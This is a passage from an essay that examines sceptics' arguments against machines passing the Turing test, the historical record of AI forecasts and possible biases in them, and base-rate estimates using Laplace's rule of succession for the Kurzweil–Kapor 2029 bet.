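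The first version of the 2019 paper was bolder, with the subtitle *Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*. Even the later version denies that machine-learning models can be extended to cope with human dialogue. Language models have since refuted this if "dialogue" includes fifteen minutes of typed chat on any subject the judge likes, but not if it means dialogue "in its full generality", as the paper's abstract puts it.

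The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument of the first. In the University at Buffalo's press release for the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, but language models learned to chat without such a revolution.

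The 2026 paper treats language models as partial models, good for example at producing mostly correct syntax. It does not discuss the passes that researchers have reported since *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Its empirical part is about standard benchmarks, which Landgrebe and Smith consider unreliable because the questions leak into the training data. They also criticise leaderboards on which users choose the better of two answers. They think these measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, rather than how a model performs in long exchanges where something is at stake. The same criticism could apply to a five-minute Turing test with lay judges.

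Landgrebe and Smith can therefore accept every pass so far. However, their main claim, that no machine will ever have general intelligence, does not specify how long a conversation must be for a machine's success in it to count against them. They do expect machines to fail on tests whose material is always new and kept out of training. Experimenters can check this, for example by having an inventive judge conduct a long interview.

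### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most prominent early critic of artificial intelligence research, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that people make sense of things against a background of skills and bodily habits they have never put into words. To understand what a chair is, for example, a person has to know how bodies bend and get tired, and how people behave at desks and dinner tables. A programmer could try to list all this as facts, but would then need rules for deciding which facts matter in a given situation, more rules for applying those rules, and so on. In Dreyfus's view, people escape this regress because they can act in the world before they can describe it.

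*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) quotes Dreyfus's opinion that the test "was just what was needed" as a goal for builders and a criterion for critics. His argument implies that a program made of explicit facts and rules will fail in open conversation. This has held up well, since nobody has built a convincing conversationalist that way. Large language models are a different case, because no programmer wrote down facts about chairs for them. They learned such facts from text about people using chairs.

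Mitchell Kapor applied similar ideas to the test itself in *Bet 1* (2002), where he and Kurzweil argue their sides of the 2029 wager. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a school exam, because that takes stored facts. But the Turing test covers everything people can talk about, and much of that comes from having a body, senses and feelings. Without human experiences, he wrote, a computer cannot fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

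Kapor also objected to Kurzweil's expectation that a machine would acquire much of its knowledge by reading. He thought that people learn mainly from experience and that books only add to that. In his view, most of what we know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that nobody has ever stated it. A machine that had read every book in the library would still lack this knowledge, and the judge would recognize it as a machine by what it didn't know.

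The judge can look for the effects of knowledge that nobody can put into words, even though the human witness cannot type out the knowledge itself. She might ask whether, while wearing mittens, it is harder to peel an orange or to turn the pages of a newspaper. Few people have considered this, but most can imagine doing both and give an answer. A machine that had only people's explicit statements about mittens might have to guess.

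Kapor probably underestimated how much knowledge of bodily experience gets into writing by accident. Many people have complained in passing about wet socks, for example. A machine that reads enough of these complaints can learn what people tend to say about wet socks, and a judge who sees only text can't test for anything more. Text may still leave gaps, though, and a determined judge may find a bodily experience that people rarely mention.

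Kapor also doubted that copying the brain's information processing would be enough, because hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought. This objection applied only to Kurzweil's method. Kapor's conclusion was more cautious than his arguments. He called it impossible to foresee "when, or even if" a machine would fool a human judge, and he limited his prediction to the term of the bet.

### French's rating games

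Robert French, a cognitive scientist, proposed that the judge ask "subcognitive" questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious associations between a person's ideas. His first example relies on the fact that people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". A judge could measure many such recognition times in a group of volunteers the day before, give both players the same task, and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the volunteers'.

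French also offered questions that look ordinary, since someone might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. The judge asks for ratings from 0 to 10 of how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal, and how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Other questions ask for ratings of a radio as a musical instrument and a pile of dry leaves as a hiding place.

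A machine cannot look up "Flugblogs", because no such word exists. An English speaker hears "flub", "thug" and "ugh" in the first half and "blob" and "bog" in the second, and finds it a poor name for a breakfast food. "Flugly" begins the same way, but it also suggests "snuggly" and "cuddly", and the "ugly" in it is rather endearing in a toy. These associations are unconscious and come from a lifetime in a particular culture with a particular kind of body, and there are far too many to program by hand. French concluded that only something that had "experienced the world as we have" would answer as we do.

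French thought the body affects a person's answers even when nobody can see it. In his example, a person exactly like us except that her eyes are on her knees would have different associations with cycling, crowded corridors and long trousers, and enough typed questions would reveal the difference. He didn't think banning such questions would help, because he saw no way to separate them from ordinary ones. Turing's own example, about whether "a winter's day" would do in a sonnet, depends on the same kind of association.

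French's scoring rule picks the witness whose ratings are closest to the volunteers' averages, so a machine that has learned those averages can beat a real person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratings are 1 for Flugblogs as a cereal, 8 for Flugly as a teddy bear and 3.5 for a radio as an instrument. A machine with no associations answers 5 each time, so it is off by 4 + 3 + 1.5 = 8.5 points in total. The human witness, who plays the cello and has strong views about radios as instruments, answers 0, 9 and 1. She is off by 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5 points, and the judge correctly picks her. But a machine that has learned from text what people typically think might answer 1, 8 and 3. It would be off by only half a point, so the rule would pick the machine. Individuals differ from the average, and a program trained on millions of people's writing may be closer to it than any real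 witness. A judge could look out for suspiciously typical answers, but she would then be using a different rule.

The argument therefore depends on whether a machine can acquire human associations without living a human life. French allowed that engineers might in theory build a machine that could fall off bicycles and taste strawberries, but he assumed that none would exist in the foreseeable future. The computer scientist Peter Turney argued in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a program without a body could find the associations in the statistics of text. French disagreed, arguing in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that Turney's program, which drew on 350 million web pages, failed on even simple examples.

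French was less sure by 2012. *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, his short article in the journal *Science*, considered what might happen as computers gained access to enormous records of speech, text, images and sound, and to better methods of analysing them. He thought that these advances might bring the test back into use. He still had a new question for the machine, about what happens when someone puts their palms together, folds the two middle fingers down so that the knuckles touch, and then tries to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers will not move apart. But French no longer ruled out that a machine with enough data could answer such questions, and he asked whether it would then count as intelligent.

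### Too hard, or hard enough

French meant his argument mainly to show that the test is a poor measure of intelligence, rather than as a forecast. He used a parable about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that something can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes and bats fail. French thought a highly intelligent machine would likewise fail the Turing test because it was not human. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, he called the test too hard for anything short of a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of ourselves.

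The philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought the test very hard, but he considered this a virtue. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, he argued that nothing could win an unrestricted game without being able to do any number of other clearly intelligent things. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". If the last two words become "feared violence", "they" means the committee instead of the group. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees, protesters and what each of them wants. A judge who can ask about anything can keep asking questions that require this kind of knowledge.

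Dennett's argument allows for a pass, but it implies that any machine that passes will be very capable, provided that the judge really uses the freedom to ask anything. Language models now handle sentences like Winograd's without much trouble, which fits his view. ELIZA's wins don't count against it, because a judge who makes small talk for five minutes is hardly testing the machine the way Dennett had in mind. He had good reason to expect that machines would take a long time to pass the demanding version, but not that they would never pass it.

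### Never, not by 2029, or not by this method

People often cite these authors together as having said that machines would never pass. They made quite different claims.

| Sceptic | What they ruled out | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | one machine that can do everything a mind can do | never, but no claim about the Turing test |
| Penrose | a proper pass by a computer | not by this method; a guess, for the foreseeable future |
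| Landgrebe and Smith | general intelligence, including dialogue on anything, in any machine | never |
| Dreyfus | human-like understanding from explicit facts and rules | not by this method |
| Kapor | a pass by 2029 under the terms of the bet | not by this date |
| French, in 1990 | a pass by a machine that has not lived as people do | not by this method |

An argument against one method should lower a forecast less than one might expect. Suppose that in 1979 someone sees three separate ways to build a machine that passes within fifty years, and gives each a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. Her probability that at least one works is

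1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

She then reads Dreyfus and becomes certain that hand-written rules, one of the three, will fail. Her forecast falls to

1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 36%.

Someone completely convinced by Dreyfus can still put the chance of a pass above one in three, because ruling out one method doesn't rule out the others. To show that no machine will ever pass, a sceptic has to exclude every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. French's 1990 argument came close to doing this for the near future, because it covered every machine that hadn't lived a human life, and he expected no other kind in that time. But he didn't anticipate how much of human experience a machine could pick up from text. Penrose's argument covers every computer, but it depends on physics that nobody has found.

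Kapor had the easiest claim to defend. He had to show only that no method would succeed within 27 years against judges who knew what to look for, so he wins the bet even if a machine passes in 2030.

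## How earlier forecasts fared, and whether wishes shaped them

When Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002, both enthusiasts and sceptics had decades of wrong forecasts behind them. An onlooker could reasonably have doubted both sides, however good their arguments sounded. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, attribute much of the error to the task itself. Experts judge best when they see similar cases often and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns this the next morning, but someone who predicts a thinking machine in thirty years gets a single answer, too late to learn much from it.

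Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a familiar kind of work will take, such as finishing a video game, but they can't say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, because nobody knows which idea is missing. Forecasters who rely on the growth of computing power treat artificial intelligence as grind, so they have to show that no new idea is needed. Many skip this step, as Turing did in his calculation about the sixty programmers.

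### Promises that came late or failed

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known failed forecasts. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) goes back to the original texts and also collects the forecasts of I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker. Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust newer forecasts. None of the forecasts in the table mentions the Turing test, so they are evidence about how well people predict artificial intelligence in general.

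| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years | failed |
| Good, 1962 | a machine will redesign itself and set off an explosion in science in about 1978 | failed |
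| Minsky, 1967 | the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved" within a generation | failed, if a generation is about thirty years |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it) | a machine will match an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years | failed |

Simon made his second forecast in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". His deadline was 1980, though popular accounts usually date the forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. He also expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines.

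But the context seems to soften Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. People could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was about as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong.

The 1970 quotation from Minsky is much less reliable. It comes from an article in *Life* by Brad Darrach, who wrote that Minsky had promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him saying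 so before 1981. Minsky's 1967 forecast, which appears in his own book, is enough to show that he was optimistic.

### Feats that sceptics thought out of reach

Sceptics made mistakes of the opposite kind.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mortimer Taube, 1961 | translation takes intuition, which computers cannot have | by 2014 programs could translate most passages understandably |
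| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | digital computers may be near the limit of what they can do | Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | a computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |

Only Taube's claim is a plain "never". He was a librarian who argued that no two languages match element by element, so a translator needs intuition. Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go, told the *New York Times* how long he thought it would take. An American advisory committee was more careful than either in 1966. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", which was true. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

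Dreyfus's record is harder to judge. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, credit him with seeing that the programs of his time would be unable to handle ambiguity and context. But he also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and he recommended thinking about non-digital machines. Dreyfus later said he had never called any achievement impossible. Armstrong and colleagues do not accept this, but Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the time.

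On Muehlhauser's reading, modern translation programs do not count against Dreyfus, because they learn from examples. Deep Blue counts against him on either reading, because it was a digital machine that won by searching enormous numbers of moves and scoring positions with rules its designers had largely worked out by hand.

### How common the early optimism was

Some of Simon and Minsky's contemporaries were more sceptical. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a modern phone, could learn to read print faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped to organise the first conference on artificial intelligence, wrote that machines smarter than people were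 "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent chose twenty years or less, 32% chose twenty to fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty. Most expected a much longer wait than Simon had. The first two groups, 59% of the total, expected such a machine by 2022, but few people claimed that one existed by then.

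Muehlhauser also suspects that the doubters wrote less. A researcher who expects a thinking machine in ten years has something exciting to publish, while one who has no idea when it will arrive usually publishes nothing. If so, optimists will be overrepresented in the old forecasts that historians collect. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s, but probably not if he had spent more than 40.

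### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Famous quotations cannot show how well forecasters usually do, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala tried to study forecasts more systematically. For their study, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines.

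Armstrong then reduced each forecast to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "between 2030 and 2070" became 2050. If someone named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision by a group that studies AI forecasting, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can yield dates fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same.

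The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) were for a date 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen forecasts had already failed by 2012, and they showed the same pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong during her career.

There is also an innocent explanation. Suppose someone gives a 3.4% chance to a breakthrough in each year that begins without one. Her chance of seeing it within twenty years is

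1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50, or 50%,

so she names a date twenty years away. If ten years pass and she learns nothing that changes the 3.4%, she will again name a date twenty years away. People who mock her for this may be right that she knows very little, but her answers are consistent.

The failed forecasts are also a biased sample. In 2012 a forecast could have failed only by predicting too early a date, since a forecast for 2050 could not yet be tested. The failures therefore cannot show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

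### A mistake in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's, was based on a mistake, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They had counted 62 forecasts by experts and 33 by others, and put 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the others in the 16-to-25-year range. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014, before Grace's correction.

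The public data had no column showing who was an expert. It did label 62 forecasts as relying on "expert authority", meaning roughly that the forecaster trusted an expert's intuition, often his own, and gave no further reasons. Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, made forecasts both with and without the label, because they gave reasons on one occasion and not on another, and this overlap makes it harder to find a difference between the two groups.

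Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
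| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although the last one has fewer than ten people. This doesn't show that experts know more, because the first two groups are both experts, and since 2000 the median date has been 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but denied that it showed experts are good at predicting AI. Experts still contradict one another, many of their forecasts have failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect them to do this well. Their disagreement is the strongest of these reasons, because when experts' dates are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong.

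The collection also contained duplicates, survey results and forecasts about other subjects. AI Impacts removed these, added a few missing forecasts, and ended up with 65. Six of them date from before 1980, and in all six the predicted wait for human-level machines was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. The early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic, but six forecasts are a small sample.

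Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from the first AI scientists, from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search that started from other social circles might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser was in a good position to criticise the collection because he and the Singularity Institute had commissioned and paid for it, according to *AI timeline prediction data*, the post in which Armstrong released it.

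Some more recent forecasts have been too early and others too late. Levermore (2023) compared AI progress with experts' predictions about particular milestones in a 2016 survey, and judged that it had been slower than they expected in games and robotics but faster in writing text and computer code. Writing text is the skill that matters most in a Turing test, so adjusting the predictions on the assumption that experts are always too optimistic would have made the forecast for that skill worse.

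### Credentials and self-assessment

The case studies by Armstrong and colleagues suggest that even a careful reader would have struggled to choose whom to believe. In 1955 Minsky, Shannon and two others proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten men would study artificial intelligence for two months. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language and form concepts. The organisers had excellent credentials and had broken the work down sensibly, and Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no training in the field who compared its researchers to alchemists, but he was much nearer the truth.

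Kurzweil's record is mixed. In a book published in 1999, he made many predictions about 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order, allowing two extra years. The volunteers made 531 assessments, 42% of which rated a statement true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. Kurzweil scored 94% (102 out of 108) and 86% (127 out of 147) in reviews that he commissioned himself.

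The gap suggests that Kurzweil may not learn well from his mistakes, because a forecaster who thinks he was right nine times in ten has little reason to change his methods or lower his confidence. He may still be right about 2029, but his own account of his record is not a good reason to think so.

### Just in time to live forever

The most specific accusation of wishful thinking is the Maes-Garreau law. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. She plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and the two reportedly matched. She did not keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named the law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Kelly's version is that most favourable predictions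 about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

Kelly's evidence was thin. He collected predictions of the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people and change the world beyond recognition, and found that about half the forecasters expected to see it if they lived to be 100. A lifespan of 100 years is a generous allowance. Turing would have been 88 in 2000 and Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029, so both of their best-known forecasts fall within it, but neither man's survival depended on a machine passing the Turing test.

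Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter idea that people predict the event will happen just before their own death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the fifty years around the expected death, about a fifth would have fallen in that ten-year window.

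The corrected data allow a second test. If everyone predicted human-level machines for the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old only about ten. Age and waiting time would have a negative correlation close to −1. The actual correlation is −0.017, practically zero.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence forecasts, but suggests that the law may still hold for forecasts of mind-copying, which might save the forecaster's life. Comparing forecasts with forecasters' ages tests only for the wish to survive. A young researcher who wants a grant and an old one who wants a legacy may both name a date twenty years away, and their ages would not reveal either motive.

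### How much wishing can do

Desirability bias is the tendency to think an event more likely because one wants it to happen. In the classic experiment, a person draws cards from a pack in which a known share are marked, and guesses before each draw whether the card will be marked. A marked card brings a gain in some rounds and a loss in others. People guess "marked" more often when it brings a gain, although the share of marked cards is the same. The psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in 2007 and found a strong effect in these card games, but much less evidence that wishes change people's estimates of probability.

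Forecasters may follow their hopes in public without believing anything false. If half the cards are marked, a player who knows this has no better reason to guess "unmarked" than "marked", so he can guess the one he hopes for. Similarly, someone who finds 15 years and 60 years about equally plausible, and has to give a journalist a single date, can choose the one he likes. If forecasters do this, wishes matter most when the evidence is weakest, and there has been very little evidence for the dates given for human-level machines.

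Public forecasts tend to be earlier than private ones. AI Impacts compared the dates people volunteered in public with the survey answers of similar people. The survey dates were about a decade later on average, although roughly half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Wishful thinking is one possible reason, but people with startling opinions are also more likely to publish them.

Choice of career probably skews forecasts too. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that experts expect human-level machines too soon, perhaps by decades, because people who expect them soon are more likely to enter the field. Suppose that half of 100 students expect such machines in 20 years and half in 80. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second become researchers, three-quarters of the field will expect them in 20 years. A survey of the field will then favor the earlier date, even though nobody has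 changed their mind to suit their hopes.

### What each side stood to gain

Enthusiasts have had reasons to promise a lot. Some hoped for longer lives, and many needed money. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Authors and companies also have books and products to sell. But the need for money can also make researchers more cautious. By 1984 senior researchers were warning one another that inflated expectations might end in an "AI winter", when disappointed funders would leave. After that, a modest forecast could be safer for a researcher's career.

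In 1950 Turing described the sceptics' motive as the "heads in the sand" objection, which says that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He wrote that people like to feel superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals may feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. He did not think the objection worth refuting and suggested consolation instead. He also explained scepticism without appealing to wishes. Everyone has seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose, and people naturally conclude that all machines must be like that.

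A person's wishes are not a reliable guide to what he will forecast. Someone who dreads thinking machines may say they are coming soon in order to frighten governments into action, and an engineer who would love to build one may have learned from twenty years of failure that it is very hard.

### Who moves the bar

Sceptics also face the charge that they raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this charge in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence, and they describe critics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success as having "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their appeal for "fair comparisons" without "anthropocentric biases". According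 to ZDNet Korea, they object to standards that people do not meet either, since nobody expects every physicist to equal Einstein. They also think that commercial interests and fear of losing jobs distort the debate.

The charge of changing the standard has some force against a critic who never says what would change his mind. But raising the standard can be reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than people thought. Enthusiasts first set the standard for chess, as early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could do nothing except play chess.

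Suppose that in 1957 someone gives a 10% chance that the first computer to become chess champion will have general intelligence. She thinks a machine with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of winning the title, and one without it only 5%. If a machine wins, her probability that it has general intelligence should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

She then learns how far fast searching can take a machine, and decides that one without general intelligence would have had a 60% chance of winning. Her answer becomes

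(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

She was right to change her standard, because she had learned something about chess. But if she had also bet that no computer would become champion, she would still have lost that bet.

People arguing about the Turing test often confuse whether a machine will pass with what passing would show about intelligence. A sceptic may decide, after a language model passes a five-minute test, that five minutes of chat reveals little about intelligence, but if he predicted that machines would fail such a test, he was still wrong. Not every demand for a longer test is a retreat. Penrose asked for extensive probing in 1990, and Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews in 2002, long before any language model could hold a conversation. Enthusiasts can also change the standard, as the organisers of the Eugene Goostman event did when they counted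 fooling 30% of the judges as a pass.

### When a motive matters

A forecaster's motive matters most when he asks people to take his word. If a car dealer says an old car will run for ten more years, a buyer should discount the claim because he wants to sell the car. If he shows her the engine and the service records, she can have a mechanic check them, and the dealer's commission won't affect what the mechanic finds. She should still ask whether he has left out any records.

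Readers had good reason to discount Kurzweil's feeling that engineers would soon understand the brain, because he had a stake in the prediction and they had little way to check it. They could give more weight to his figures for the price of computing, which anyone could compare with the market. Kapor stood to win a bet by doubting machines, but that doesn't refute his claim that they cannot learn about bodily life from books. A judge can test that claim by asking a language model about mittens and oranges.

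## What base rates alone would have predicted

A forecaster in 2002 could have ignored Kurzweil's and Kapor's arguments and used only the base rate. No machine had ever passed the Turing test, so that rate, passes divided by attempts, was zero. Zero is a poor forecast because every invention has a record of zero until it first works. The forecaster would have needed a method that gives a small but nonzero chance to something that has never happened.

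### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a rule for estimating the chance of success from past tries, when he asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule assumes that every try has the same unknown chance of success. At the start, it treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and each failure then makes low values more plausible. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n real failures, that makes one success in n + 2 tries, so the next try has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

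Suppose an angler casts three times into an unfamiliar pond and catches nothing. The rule gives her next cast a one-in-five chance of success, and so a four-in-five chance of failure. If that cast fails too, the following one has a 5/6 chance of failure, and so on. Her chance of catching nothing in four more casts is

4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 4/8, or 50%,

so she also has a 50% chance of at least one fish. The numbers in the middle always cancel. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is therefore

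m / (n + m + 1).

### Years or contests

To apply the rule to the 2029 deadline, a forecaster in 2002 has to decide what counts as a try. She might count calendar years. The 52 years from 1950 to 2001 had gone by without a pass, and 28 remained, from 2002 to 2029. Her forecast is

28 / (52 + 28 + 1) = 28/81 ≈ 35%.

A second forecaster objects that a year is not a try unless somebody puts a machine in front of judges. He counts the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for the most human-like program, which had taken place 11 times from 1991 to 2001 without a pass. If he expects one contest a year until 2029, his forecast is

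28 / (11 + 28 + 1) = 28/40 = 70%.

The two forecasters agree about every fact and use the same rule, but one answer is twice the other because they start counting from different dates. Counting calendar years from 1991 would also give 70%, and counting months from 1950 would still give 35%. The result depends, in effect, on how long the time ahead is relative to the time already spent, and 28 years is more than twice 11 but only about half of 52.

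The second forecaster could be stricter still. Until 1995, the organisers restricted judges to a single topic. If he counts only the seven unrestricted contests, his forecast rises to 28/36, or 78%. The stricter definition of a real test makes a pass look more likely because it excludes four failures.

He also has to guess how many more tries there will be. The Loebner contest stopped comparing programs with people after 2018, so there were 17 more such contests, not 28. If he had known this, he would have said 17/29, or 59%. That would still be the chance of a pass in a Loebner contest, which would not have settled a bet that requires two-hour interviews.

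### From "by 2029" to "eventually"

After 52 years without a pass, the rule gives a 65% chance of one within the next hundred years and a 95% chance within the next thousand. The chance approaches 100% as the deadline is extended further.

Laplace's rule assumes from the start that machines will pass some day, so this result is not evidence that they will. The rule spreads belief evenly over all chances of success between 0% and 100%, which gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. If the chance is above zero, however small, endless tries will eventually produce a success. The same reasoning would show that somebody will one day build a perpetual motion machine.

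A fairer calculation gives the sceptics some weight. Suppose that in 1950 someone thinks there is a 10% probability that no machine can ever pass, and otherwise follows Laplace. If a pass is impossible, 52 failures in a row are certain. If it is possible, the rule gives such a run a chance of only 1/53. By 2002, her probability that a pass is impossible should be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/53) ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

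Her estimate of the chance that a machine will pass by 2029 falls from 35% to about 5%, and she gives a 15% chance that one ever will. She makes this change without hearing any arguments about Gödel or the human body.

That should make her suspicious of the calculation. Laplace's rule gives the first try a 50% chance of success, so she started by assuming that, if machines could pass at all, there was a 50% chance that one would in 1950 and a 91% chance that one would by the end of 1959. Even Turing, who was an optimist, expected it to take about fifty years. The failures of the 1950s refuted an absurdly hopeful timeline, but in the calculation they counted as evidence that machines can't pass at all.

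### Why failed years are weak evidence

Both the near-certain pass and the near-certain failure depend on treating each year of research as a separate draw with a fixed chance of success. Suppose a boy tries to reach a high shelf on every birthday from his second to his ninth and fails all eight times. Laplace's rule gives him a 10% chance on his tenth birthday and a smaller chance after each further failure. But his mother knows that he was two centimetres short last time and grows about six centimetres a year, so she expects him to reach it at ten.

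The rule doesn't account for technical progress. Engineers in 2001 had far faster computers than Turing had, much more electronic text, and methods for learning from examples that nobody had in 1950. Yet if no machine passes in the meantime, the rule's estimate of the chance of a pass in a single year falls from 1/54 in 2002 to 1/64 in 2012, even though engineers have better tools in 2012.

The failures were not independent either. If a convincing program needs anything like the storage GPT-3 takes up, every attempt in the 1950s was bound to fail for lack of storage, so ten of those failures are hardly more informative than one.

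The sceptics' habit of judging all machines by the narrow ones they had seen, which Turing called "scientific induction", has the same weakness. He thought most claims that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream came from this habit. He attributed many of the familiar machines' limits to their tiny storage. Until fairly recently, he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare, and complaining that machines lacked variety in their behaviour amounted to saying that they lacked storage.

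Nearly all of the thousands of machines in the sample were held back by their small storage, so looking at a thousand more would have revealed nothing about a machine with a million times as much. Turing compared generalizing from these machines to the mistake of English children who have met plenty of people, all in one country, and decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

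His warning against judging all possible machines by examples like typewriters and looms also applies to enthusiasts. Programs' victories over the champions at chess and Go don't show that machines will master every human skill, because board games aren't a fair sample of those skills. They have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times.

### Starting from a lower chance

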